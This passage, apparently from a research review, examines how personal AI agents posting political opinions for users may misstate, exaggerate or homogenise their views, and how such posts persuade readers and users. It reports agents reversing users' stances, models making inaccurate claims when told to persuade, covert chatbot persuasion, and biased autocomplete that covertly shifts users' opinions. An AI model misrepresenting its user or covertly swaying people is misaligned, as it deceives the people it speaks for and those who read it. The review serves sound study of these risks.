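The researchers conclude that a statement that feels close to everybody tends to be vague, while one that names an actor or a deadline loses support. This is plausible, and familiar from human committees, but the two judges disagreed about the statements. One found that they represented users worse than the plain summary in about three-quarters of the clear cases, and the other found them better in 87%. No user judged any of the statements. The judges also relied on the stored profiles and opinions, so if an agent had misunderstood its user, they would have counted a statement that repeated the mistake as representative.

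### Hardly anyone corrects their agent

Habermolt users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has submitted, and the platform sends a weekly email to remind them. The email leads with the unreviewed action that the platform's model judge rates most likely to misrepresent the user, and links to the page where they can change it. This is a sensible use of users' limited time, but the judge relies on the agent's memory of the user, so it will miss errors caused by mistakes or gaps in that memory.

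Only 8 of the 91 users who submitted an opinion through a Habermolt agent ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Even the British writers, who had the AI's text in front of them, edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and volunteers who get a weekly email are probably no more careful. Low and colleagues interpret the small number of users who revised as a failure of the correction system, and the other users' silence shouldn't count as approval.

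When users did make a correction, it usually updated their profile, so later opinions could improve. But it didn't change opinions the agent had already submitted in similar debates. Users would have to find and fix each of those, which would take longer the more active the agent had been.

### What gives an agent influence

In Google DeepMind's *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) studied how agents negotiate. They call an agent "pluralistic" if it represents one person's view in a group discussion. They began with open-ended debates in which agents for simulated people wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. In all 1,000 debates, the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity. More than nine in ten of the resulting policies required human approval for some kinds of action. When the researchers showed the simulated people a policy from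 a group they had not been in, 69% still found the rule they most wanted in it.

So much agreement left little to study, so the researchers switched to a task where conflict was unavoidable. In each discussion, five agents had to divide a budget among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and people's ownership of their data. After each round, a separate model updated the group's budget. The main experiment included 5,947 of these discussions, all with agents acting for simulated people.

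The researchers measured an agent's influence by how closely the group's final budget matched what its person had wanted:

match = 100 − ½ × (sum of the four differences)

If a person wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10% and the group chose 25% for everything, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the match is 100 − 20 = 80.

Agents had more influence when their user told them to write longer messages, to be less cooperative, or to state the exact percentages the user wanted. Exaggerating those percentages helped less than giving the true ones. An instruction to use logic instead of personal stories made no difference. Agents also had more influence when they spoke later in the round. Among the five models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least, with no significant differences between GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

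A separate run of 6,000 discussions, using only Gemini models, shows how large such effects can be. The first two rows rest on the assumption that the effect grows evenly across the range.

| Change to the agent | Gain in match, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 words per message instead of 5 | about 3.4 |
| Lowest cooperativeness instead of highest | about 3.1 |
| True percentages instead of none | 2.5 |
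| Exaggerated percentages instead of none | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.3 |

These gains are substantial compared with the benefit of having an agent at all. The final budget's match with a person's wishes averaged 75.0 when that person had an agent in the group, and 68.8 when the budget came from another group on the same topic. Having an agent therefore added about 6 points, and telling it to be long-winded added more than half as much again.

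This matters for drift because an agent's tone can affect results. If a model makes a blunt user sound friendly and accommodating, she may get less of what she wants, even if the agent states her position perfectly. Two users with the same opinions could get different results because they picked different models. But the experiment doesn't measure whether the agents' messages were faithful. An agent could misstate half of its user's reasons and still move the budget in the direction the user wants.

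### How people felt about being represented

In the last part of the study, 746 Americans tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on different topics. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, they gave their views to a single model that wrote the budget alone. Comparing the three on a scale from 1 to 10, they rated speaking for themselves at 7.6, having an agent speak for them at 6.9, and the single model at 6.1.

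The researchers emphasise that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and speaking for oneself. On a questionnaire that people filled in after each process, agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single model, and speaking for oneself scored 0.38 above it (0.26 / 0.38 = 68%). In the side-by-side comparison, the same calculation gives 58% (0.33 / 0.57). People rated having an agent about as fair as speaking for themselves.

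Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had not said anything they wouldn't have said. But one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled," and people whose agents had instructions to be less cooperative were more enthusiastic about being represented. So these models' usual politeness may be the wrong default for an advocate.

Judgments of accuracy explained almost none of the preference for speaking in person. People apparently value taking part for its own sake, so a perfectly faithful agent might still leave them less satisfied. Opinions on whether to send an agent split evenly when the discussion was with other humans instead of AI agents. Eighty percent of respondents were moderately or extremely worried that somebody could manipulate such a system.

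These answers are encouraging, and they are the closest thing available to users' own verdicts on their agents. But they came after one short discussion about AI policy, on questions such as whether deepfakes call for better detection or tougher penalties, which don't divide people the way abortion or immigration does. The British writers also approved of texts that made them seem more extreme than they were, so people can feel accurately represented overall even when a text has drifted from their views. Participants' own budgets also changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent had spoken for them. Some of that change is probably ordinary inconsistency, but some participants may have judged their agents after their own views had moved.

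### The comparison nobody has made

Measuring drift in the field would require recording a user's position on a political question before the agent writes, then collecting the agent's post and the user's opinion of it. No field study published by early December 2026 appears to have all three for a large number of people. The Moltbook researchers have agents' posts and owners' tweets, but these are usually on different subjects, and the researchers never asked the owners for their views. Habermolt lets its users object, but almost none do. DeepMind's researchers recorded what each participant wanted beforehand and what the agent then said, but they report only how people felt about the process overall. They plan to release their data, which would let others check which budget each agent's messages argued for.

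Without that comparison, the three projects can't show how large political drift is or which way it goes. The Moltbook correlation of 0.061 doesn't prove that agents distort their owners' politics, since most of the agents weren't discussing politics. The satisfaction of the participants at DeepMind doesn't rule out distortion either. The identical openings on Habermolt are the best sign of a problem in actual use, and they point to homogenisation rather than a pull towards the left or right.

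The nearest attempt at a direct check, *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), had people help build agents that represent their preferences about energy, such as when to sell surplus solar power. The researchers asked participants how well the agents represented them, and planned to compare each person's answers to survey questions with their agent's. The paper's subtitle includes the warning that "participation may drive overtrust". If that also holds for politics, the users who put the most work into their agents could be the least likely to notice when those agents misrepresent them.

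## Persuasion of readers and of users themselves

A post that misstates its user's view does more damage if it changes someone's mind. It could persuade a reader, who takes it for the user's honest opinion, or the user, who may come to believe what her agent wrote. Most evidence on readers comes from experiments with chatbots that researchers instructed to persuade people, and most evidence on users comes from experiments in which people wrote with a deliberately biased assistant. None of these experiments used a personal agent.

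### Conversations, messages and facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who discussed political issues with 19 models, which argued for positions the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points. Telling them to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Personalising the arguments added only 0.4 points on average.

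In another part of the study, people just read a 200-word message from a model, which is closer to reading a forum post. Conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than reading its message, so the message alone must have moved opinion by about 7 points (2.94 / 0.41). The figures for GPT-4.5 give almost the same result. A single post could therefore have a sizeable immediate effect, at least if people read it as carefully as paid participants do.

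The more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded, but telling models to supply facts also made them less accurate. In the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the "facts and evidence" instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. This matters for personal agents because writing assistants add information even when they aren't asked to persuade anyone, as the British paragraphs showed, and that information may persuade people even if some of it is invented.

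A conservative's agent could state her position correctly and still make more false claims on her behalf than a socialist's agent would on his. In a 2025 *Nature* study, chatbots argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. According to Nature Asia, the models made more inaccurate claims for right-wing candidates in all three countries.

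### Models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with people who persuade others in competitions or for a living. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human, so the results are more relevant to posts that readers assume a person wrote. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

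| Human persuader | Shift in opinion compared with a non-political chat | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

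The models replied almost instantly and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The researchers changed length and speed together, so it isn't clear which one mattered. They attribute the advantage to the number of claims the models made, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under these limits. But judging by the reported gains from coaching, the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation and still tied with the limited models, so the number of claims can't be the whole explanation.

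An agent that writes one short reply may be no more persuasive than a champion debater, but that is still about twice as persuasive as an ordinary participant, which most users are. If the agent misstates its user's view, it will probably sway more people than the user would have by expressing her view badly.

The effects faded, however. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. A misleading post could therefore matter much more in the week before a vote than a year earlier.

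Models can also affect what people do. People who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who had a neutral chat, while people who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour too. But effects on attitudes and on actions don't always go together, so a post could get people to sign a petition without changing many opinions, or change opinions without getting many people to sign.

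The choice of model also matters, as it did when agents negotiated budgets. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### A political leaning persuades less than an argument

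These models were instructed to persuade people. A drifting agent has no instructions to promote its model's politics, so the question is whether a political leaning persuades anyone by itself. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared people who had an ordinary informational conversation with a model and people whose model was explicitly told to argue for a side. The explicit instructions had a clear effect. The ordinary conversations had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

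This is reassuring about a model that merely lets its preferences show. It is less reassuring about an agent that has been told to argue, because that agent will argue for whichever side it puts in the post. Suppose that each post moves its readers 7 points towards the side it takes, and that the agent reverses its user's stance in 7.6% of posts, the rate at which GPT-5.4's arguments for mild supporters came out on the wrong side in *Stance Drift*. The average effect in the user's favour is

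0.924 × 7 − 0.076 × 7 ≈ 5.9 points

The reversals reduce her posts' average effect on readers by only about 1 point. But readers of a reversed post end up 14 points away from where a correct post would have left them, and she will never know who those readers were.

Exaggeration is harder to assess this way. Someone who mildly supports a fuel tax may be pleased if a forceful post wins people over, but may not be if it persuades them to support a higher tax than she wants. The experiments measure only whether readers moved towards the stated position, so both results count as success.

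Drift also adds less persuasion than these figures suggest, because the user's own post would have persuaded some readers too. The relevant comparison is between that post and the agent's. Röttger and colleagues compared AI-assisted paragraphs with unaided ones and found a difference of only 1.41 points.

### Outside the survey

Participants in these studies were paid for their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that tried to persuade users only when the subject came up naturally. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used this chatbot, which covertly argued against their view on an economic policy. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

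Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political debate. The covert arguments may have been weak, or people may have given the chatbot few chances to make them. The second explanation would matter more for an agent's readers, who can scroll past a post as easily as users can avoid talking about tariffs.

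Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that no evidence shows strong AI persuasion in the real world, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have had the tools for some time. That is a fair challenge to taking the 10-point effects at face value. But campaigns and intelligence agencies seldom publish their results, and good field evidence is scarce. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses one attempt to collect it. University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum, but the preprint reporting their results is no longer available.

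Readers' beliefs about the author could strengthen or weaken the persuasive effect. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed subjects such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise with a language model, which some of them thought was a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. An agent's readers will usually think a person is writing, so they may resist more than the participants who knew they were talking to an AI.

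People resist persuasion more when they know somebody is trying to influence them. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. A neighbour reading a housing forum gets no such notice. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing this intent before a conversation reduced persuasion. In one version, a card showed participants the chatbot's exact instructions. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. When an agent posts under a neighbour's name, readers have reason to suspect her political bias but not the model's.

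These results suggest that a label saying "written by an AI agent" may do little to protect readers. It doesn't show the agent's instructions or what its user thinks, and Tomaino's results suggest that it could discourage people from arguing back.

Another gap in the evidence is persuasion between people who know each other. Nearly all the experiments involved strangers, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that messages between acquaintances can be unusually effective. Someone who ignores political arguments online might still take notice when a friend seems to have changed sides. If the friend's agent wrote the post, the model's argument benefits from the reader's trust in the friend, and no study has measured how much that adds.

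### Writing with a biased assistant

The user may be easier to influence than her readers, because the text is presented as her own opinion. In an early experiment with GPT-3, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. Independent judges rated the posts, and the writers later answered a survey about their own attitudes. Both the posts and the attitudes shifted towards the assistant's side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to write a paragraph agreeing with it.

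Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 participants, published in *Science Advances* in 2026 and described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In one, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help.

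People who wrote about standardised testing with the AI's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. That shift is about 12% of the scale's range, similar to the effect of a conversation with a chatbot that is trying to persuade. Few people have strong feelings about standardised testing, though, so the shift might be smaller on an issue like abortion. Reading a list of arguments had a weaker effect than writing with the suggestions, so new information can't fully explain the shift.

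The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. People who reject suggestions may differ from other writers in ways that also affect their opinions, which weakens this evidence. But if the finding holds, deleting the model's sentences doesn't fully undo their effect.

The other experiment dealt with the problem of prior opinions by recording them weeks before the writing task. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4's suggestions leaned left or right depending on the topic. Attitudes moved in the direction of the suggestions, while the control group's did not change.

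Most participants who saw the biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most firmly denied that it had influenced them. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift in their opinions, nor did telling others about it straight afterwards. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* quotes Williams-Ceci as being surprised by this, since both kinds of warning have protected people against misinformation.

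Warnings do seem to help against chatbots. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a protective effect, as do the experiments with disclosure. One plausible reason warnings work better here than with autocomplete is that a chatbot is visibly separate from the user, so a warned person knows whose arguments to resist. An autocomplete suggestion appears partway through the user's own sentence, with no separate speaker to resist. No experiment has compared warnings for chatbots and autocomplete directly, and the studies used different topics and warnings. But a notice in an agent's settings that reads "this model may be biased" would more closely resemble the warnings that failed with autocomplete.

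### When the user comes to agree with her agent

This creates a problem for anyone trying to measure drift. Suppose a user is at +20 on rent caps, on the scale from −100 to +100, and her agent drafts a post at +50. The drift is 30 points. If reading and approving the draft moves her own view halfway towards it, she is now at +35, and a researcher who asks for her opinion afterwards finds a gap of only 15. In general, if m is the fraction of the distance that she moves, then

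apparent drift = (1 − m) × actual drift

When m is 1, she agrees with the post completely and the apparent drift is zero. She would honestly say that the agent had represented her well.

Measures for a whole group fail in the same way. If supporters and opponents all move the same fraction of the way toward their agents' posts, the apparent pull and exaggeration both shrink by that fraction. Homogenisation can also disappear from the measurements. If a hundred users with different views all adopt the opinion their agents wrote for them, the posts will be no more alike than the users' new views.

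An agent that keeps a long-term profile could make this worse. In a simple example, the agent always writes 10 points above the stance in the profile, the user moves halfway towards each post, and the agent then saves her new view. She starts at +20, reads a post at +30 and moves to +25. The next post is at +35, and she moves to +30. After four posts she is at +40, yet a check after any single post would show only a 5-point gap between the post and her new view.

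It is unknown whether real users would be persuaded in this way. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so they can't say whether the effects of repeated exposure accumulate. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* offers a rough parallel. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed about a third of their answers when the AI disagreed and almost none when it agreed, and working with a biased AI increased their own bias. But people rarely have a stake in how sad a set of faces looks. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, by contrast, users who talked to a covertly biased model barely changed their minds. That chatbot argued against its users, though, and did not write in their names.

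A change of mind isn't necessarily a fault, since a user may have accepted a good argument in her agent's draft just as she might have accepted it from a newspaper. People's answers also vary from one week to the next without any AI. The second autocomplete experiment accounted for this by measuring how far people's opinions had moved from an earlier record and comparing that with the movement in a control group that wrote alone. This comparison still can't show whether a user would be glad of the change.

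### Posts the user never reads

An agent that posts without review removes most of the ways writing could influence its user. Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations for the autocomplete effect. People may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written to avoid feeling inconsistent, they may infer their attitudes from their own words, or the arguments may be fresh in their minds. All three require the user to have written or at least seen the text. If a user's agent argued for rent caps overnight and she never opened the thread, the post had no obvious way to change her view.

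She could still come across the post later. A neighbour might say, "I didn't know you felt so strongly about this," and she might find it easier to defend the post than to explain that a program wrote it. Defending it would then give her the same reasons to change her mind as writing it would have. No experiment has tested this guess, but a public post in one's own name is harder to disown than an essay for a survey.

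Until a user reads or hears about her agent's post, it can't change her opinion, so researchers can measure the full drift by comparing the two, even if nobody asked for her opinion beforehand. A late comparison is most likely to miss drift among users who read and approve every draft, because the drafts may have changed their opinions.

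## From many altered posts to public opinion

A reader who changes her mind because of an altered post may then write a post of her own. If her agent alters that one too, the model's bias enters the discussion again, and her readers can pass it on. Shifts too small to matter in one post could add up this way across a network. Nobody has measured this on a real platform. The evidence consists of mathematical models, simulations, experiments on how much AI-assisted texts resemble each other, and tests of how readily language models follow a group.

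### How a small bias can grow

Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person starts with an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). In every round, she averages that initial opinion with the opinions she perceives among the people she follows:

new opinion = L × initial opinion + (1 − L) × average perceived opinion

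L (the paper's λ) is her *stubbornness*. If L is 0.3, 30% of her current opinion always comes from her initial one and 70% from other people's posts.

The new part is an AI that sits between people. When someone's opinion is x, her readers perceive

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

where v is the position the AI pulls towards and m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original opinion survives. With m = 0.8 and v = 0.7, an opinion of 0.4 appears as 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46. The effect is the same as giving every user an extra contact who posts v in every round and never changes their mind.

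Suppose that the average opinion starts at 0.4. The *one-off bias* is the amount by which the AI shifts the average post before anyone has influenced anyone else:

one-off bias = (1 − m) × (v − starting average) = 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

In the first round, people give 70% of the weight to posts that are 0.06 too high, so the average opinion rises by 0.042. When people write their next posts, the AI preserves 80% of that rise, and readers again give posts 70% of the weight. The second round therefore adds 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the first rise, or about 0.024. The third adds about 0.013, and so on, for a total rise of 0.042 / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.095.

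The general formula requires everyone to be equally stubborn and influence to be balanced, meaning that each person affects others as much as they affect her:

long-run shift = one-off bias × (1 − L) / (L + (1 − L)(1 − m))

In the example, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.59. The average opinion ends at about 0.495, and the posts by then average 0.536. The discussion therefore appears to lean in favour, although the people in it still lean very slightly against on average.

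The network amplifies the bias only when m(1 − L) is greater than L, and the result depends heavily on how stubborn people are. The other numbers are the same as before.

| Stubbornness (L) | Multiplier | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.193 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.024 |

On an issue like abortion, where many people's views hardly change, the shift could be smaller than the bias in the posts. It would also disappear if people stopped using the AI, because in this model they always give some weight to their initial opinions.

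### Simulations on real networks

Influence on real platforms is uneven because a few accounts have huge audiences. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore ran simulations that used invented opinions but real connections from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter network had 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. The researchers replaced the straight-line formula with curves estimated from Gemma 3 12B's edits of human-written posts, so the simulations included the biases found in their editing experiment.

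In one set of runs on abortion, 40% of users started out leaning in favour and 60% against, with an average stubbornness of 0.3. Without AI, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side. The more users had the AI edit their posts, the further the average opinion moved towards "in favour". Across topics, a larger editing bias generally went with a larger long-run shift in opinion.

The researchers then assumed that 60% of users had adopted the AI and varied both stubbornness and the initial split. On abortion, opinion always shifted in the direction of the AI's bias. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. It was at most 8.9 times the one-off bias.

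The 8.9 figure is a maximum and a poor guide to what a typical population would experience. The ratio can be large simply because the one-off bias is small. If that bias were 0.01, a shift 8.9 times as large would still be under a tenth of the scale. In the straight-line formula, the multiplier cannot exceed (1 − L)/L, so reaching 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. The simulations can exceed that limit because a curved transformation can amplify opinions near the middle much more strongly.

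The simulation also makes the generous assumption that adopters use the AI for every post. LinkedIn has since withdrawn its "improve my post" feature, which was the paper's main real example. A personal agent with a standing instruction fits the assumption better, because every post it writes goes through the model. Lower adoption also reduces the effect less than proportionally. If 60% of users in the worked example had the AI, spread evenly through the network, the shift would be about 0.066, or nearly 70% of the shift with universal use.

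### Fixed ties, no backlash and trusting readers

Researchers have compared the original Friedkin–Johnsen model with experiments and real-world data, but nobody has done this for the version with AI. Several of the AI version's assumptions could make the predicted shift too large or too small.

In the model, people never unfollow anyone, but real users often unfollow people they disagree with and end up reading mostly their own side. Michaud and Jansson (2026) worked out what such unfollowing could do when an AI exaggerates mild opinions, in *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model*. The straight-line formula can't represent exaggeration, because m is below 1 and every post moves closer to v.

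Their model has two opposed groups. If both groups read the same mixture of posts, exaggeration can't drive them apart by itself, because it changes what both sides read in the same way. If people mostly read their own side, it can. In a simple case of their model, the gap between two mildly opposed groups grows when

a × h > 1

Here a is the factor by which the AI strengthens mild opinions, and h is how separate the groups' reading is, from 0 (everyone reads the same mixture) to 1 (each group reads only its own posts). Without AI, a is 1, so if h is 0.6, the product ah is 0.6 and the gap closes. An AI that doubles the strength of mild opinions raises the product to 1.2, and the gap widens. But exaggeration also strengthens any lean the two groups share, at least as quickly, so a population that starts slightly off balance could end up on one side instead of split. This is a theoretical result,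 with no data on real users.

The model of Tsirtsis and colleagues also omits backlash. People in it always move towards the opinions they perceive, whereas a heated post from the other side might make a real reader hold their own view more firmly. Michaud and Jansson mention other models in which people move away from opinions very unlike their own, and large disagreements can grow. Backlash could therefore reduce the shift in average opinion and still leave people further apart.

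Readers might also trust posts less if they suspected that an AI had written them. If people in the worked example gave others' posts half as much weight and relied more on their initial opinions, the shift would fall from 0.095 to about 0.029. But they might not discount the posts, since Tomaino's participants were persuaded more when they believed their partner was an AI. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed in its code or thought it couldn't really hold an opinion. The main experiments used conversations, though, and someone who suspects that a forum post is automated may scroll past it.

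In an appendix, Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed two assumptions by letting people become less stubborn as the posts around them moved further from their initial opinion, and less likely to use AI as their own opinions became stronger. Opinion shifted further towards the AI's side when strongly opinionated people were quicker to stop using AI, and less far when people became less stubborn more easily. One would expect the opposite in both cases, and the appendix doesn't explain either result.

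The model also treats a user's altered post as influencing only her readers, although the autocomplete experiments suggest that it could change her own opinion too.

### More than one AI

The formula assumes that a single AI pulls everyone towards the same position. If users' agents ran on different models, each model would have its own v. If the models pulled equally hard and their users were spread evenly through the network, the average opinion would move roughly as if one AI were pulling towards the average of those positions. If half the users in the worked example had an AI that pulled towards 0.7 and half had one that pulled towards 0.1, the average pull would be towards 0.4. The average opinion starts there, so it wouldn't shift.

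Competition between developers may not cancel out much of the drift, since the models in the editing experiment mostly pushed posts in similar directions. Users may also be spread unevenly across models. If conservatives chose Grok, liberals chose something else and each side read mainly its own posts, the differences between models could push the two groups' opinions further apart.

A personal agent could also have a different v for every user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models an AI that pulls each person towards a record of their own past values, which is close to an agent with an accurate but outdated profile. If each agent pulled towards its user's initial opinion, the pulls would average out and the formula would give a shift of zero. But the agents would slow changes of mind. If a user had come to support rent caps, some of her old doubts would still appear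 in her posts.

The opposite case is a tool that every reader on a platform shares. The model also covers such tools, because f can describe how an AI writes posts or how it presents other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the "Explain this post" button on X by running its published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from 2016. Grok produced 1,170 claims, which GPT-5.4 classified. The share of claims supporting the post's side was 35% for pro-choice posts and more than half for pro-life posts.

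The researchers estimated this gap at 24 percentage points and traced most of it to one instruction, which asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without that instruction, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. A platform could therefore change v for all its readers by editing one such instruction.

### Variety can fall while the average stays put

Homogenisation is a separate problem from where average opinion ends up, as an example with five invented users on the same scale from 0 to 1 shows.

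| What happens to the posts | Positions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (users' own views) | 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| An AI with m = 0.5 and v = 0.4 edits them | 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| An AI adds 0.1 to every post | 0.20, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| An AI with m = 0.8 and v = 0.7 edits them | 0.22, 0.38, 0.46, 0.54, 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

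The AI in the second row halves the variety of opinion without moving the average. The one in the third row moves the average without changing the variety. The AI in the last row, which is the one from the worked example, does both.

Most research on homogenisation measures the variety of words and ideas instead of political positions. In an experiment by Padmakumar and He (2023), people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with a model trained on human feedback to follow instructions better. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that essays by different people were less varied when written with the instruction-following model. The same paper describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more alike.

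*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises a similar result for brainstorming. People who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but their ideas overlapped more with one another's. This helps explain why homogenisation is hard to notice, since each user can see that her own text has improved but doesn't see the other texts.

The same paper describes a 2025 analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays. As more essays were added, those written by people kept contributing more new ideas than those written by GPT-4, even after the researchers changed the prompts and settings to encourage variety. When a city council reads comments on rent control, the hundredth comment from an agent may therefore add little that councillors haven't already read.

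In the essay trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, essays written without AI were widely scattered on a map that places texts with similar meanings near each other. Essays by heavy AI users formed a tight cluster in an area that contained no unaided essays. t-SNE, the method used to draw the map, shows well which texts are neighbours but distorts distances, so the tightness of the cluster doesn't measure how much variety was lost. The heavy users had also chosen to rely on the model.

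Switching to another model may not restore the variety, since all three models in the researchers' editing experiment moved student essays in a similar direction. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) raises the possibility that using several assistants with different roles could expose writers to a wider range of ideas, at the risk of distracting them.

How far these results apply to personal agents depends on who does the writing. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* criticises earlier research for mostly comparing texts written entirely by AI with texts written entirely by people, because students usually mix the two. For an agent that posts without review, however, that comparison is the more relevant one. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) similarly notes that in research on assisted writing, the person stays in charge. When the AI runs most of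 the process, the question becomes how much variety the person's contribution can put back. The interviews on Habermolt are one such contribution.

Homogenisation could also spread beyond the people who use AI. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, notes that people tend to match the tone of whoever they are talking to, so those who only read or answer AI-written text may pick up its style.

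### Where variety survives

In the same essay trial, however, essays by people who used the model only as a reference covered much the same area of the map as essays by people who wrote without AI. Homogenisation therefore seems to depend on how much of the writing people hand over to the model.

Moltbook is a different kind of counterexample, because the forum's overall content stabilized without its agents all writing the same thing. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared embeddings of the posts from day to day. After an initial burst of activity, the average content barely changed from one day to the next, but individual posts remained quite different from each other and new phrases kept replacing old ones.

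This is reassuring about a forum where agents discuss everything from software to religion. It is weaker evidence of variety on a single question, because two posts on different subjects will look dissimilar even if both follow their model's habits closely. On Habermolt, where agents answered the same question, many of their opinions were very similar.

### Do agents follow the crowd?

In the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, people influence each other but the AI stays fixed. A real agent reads the thread before it posts, so other people's posts may affect what it writes even if its user's opinion hasn't changed. If every agent posted a position halfway between its user's and the discussion's average, the average would stay the same and the variety would halve, as in the second row of the table. If agents instead tended to join the larger side, minority views could disappear from the discussion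 even though people still held them.

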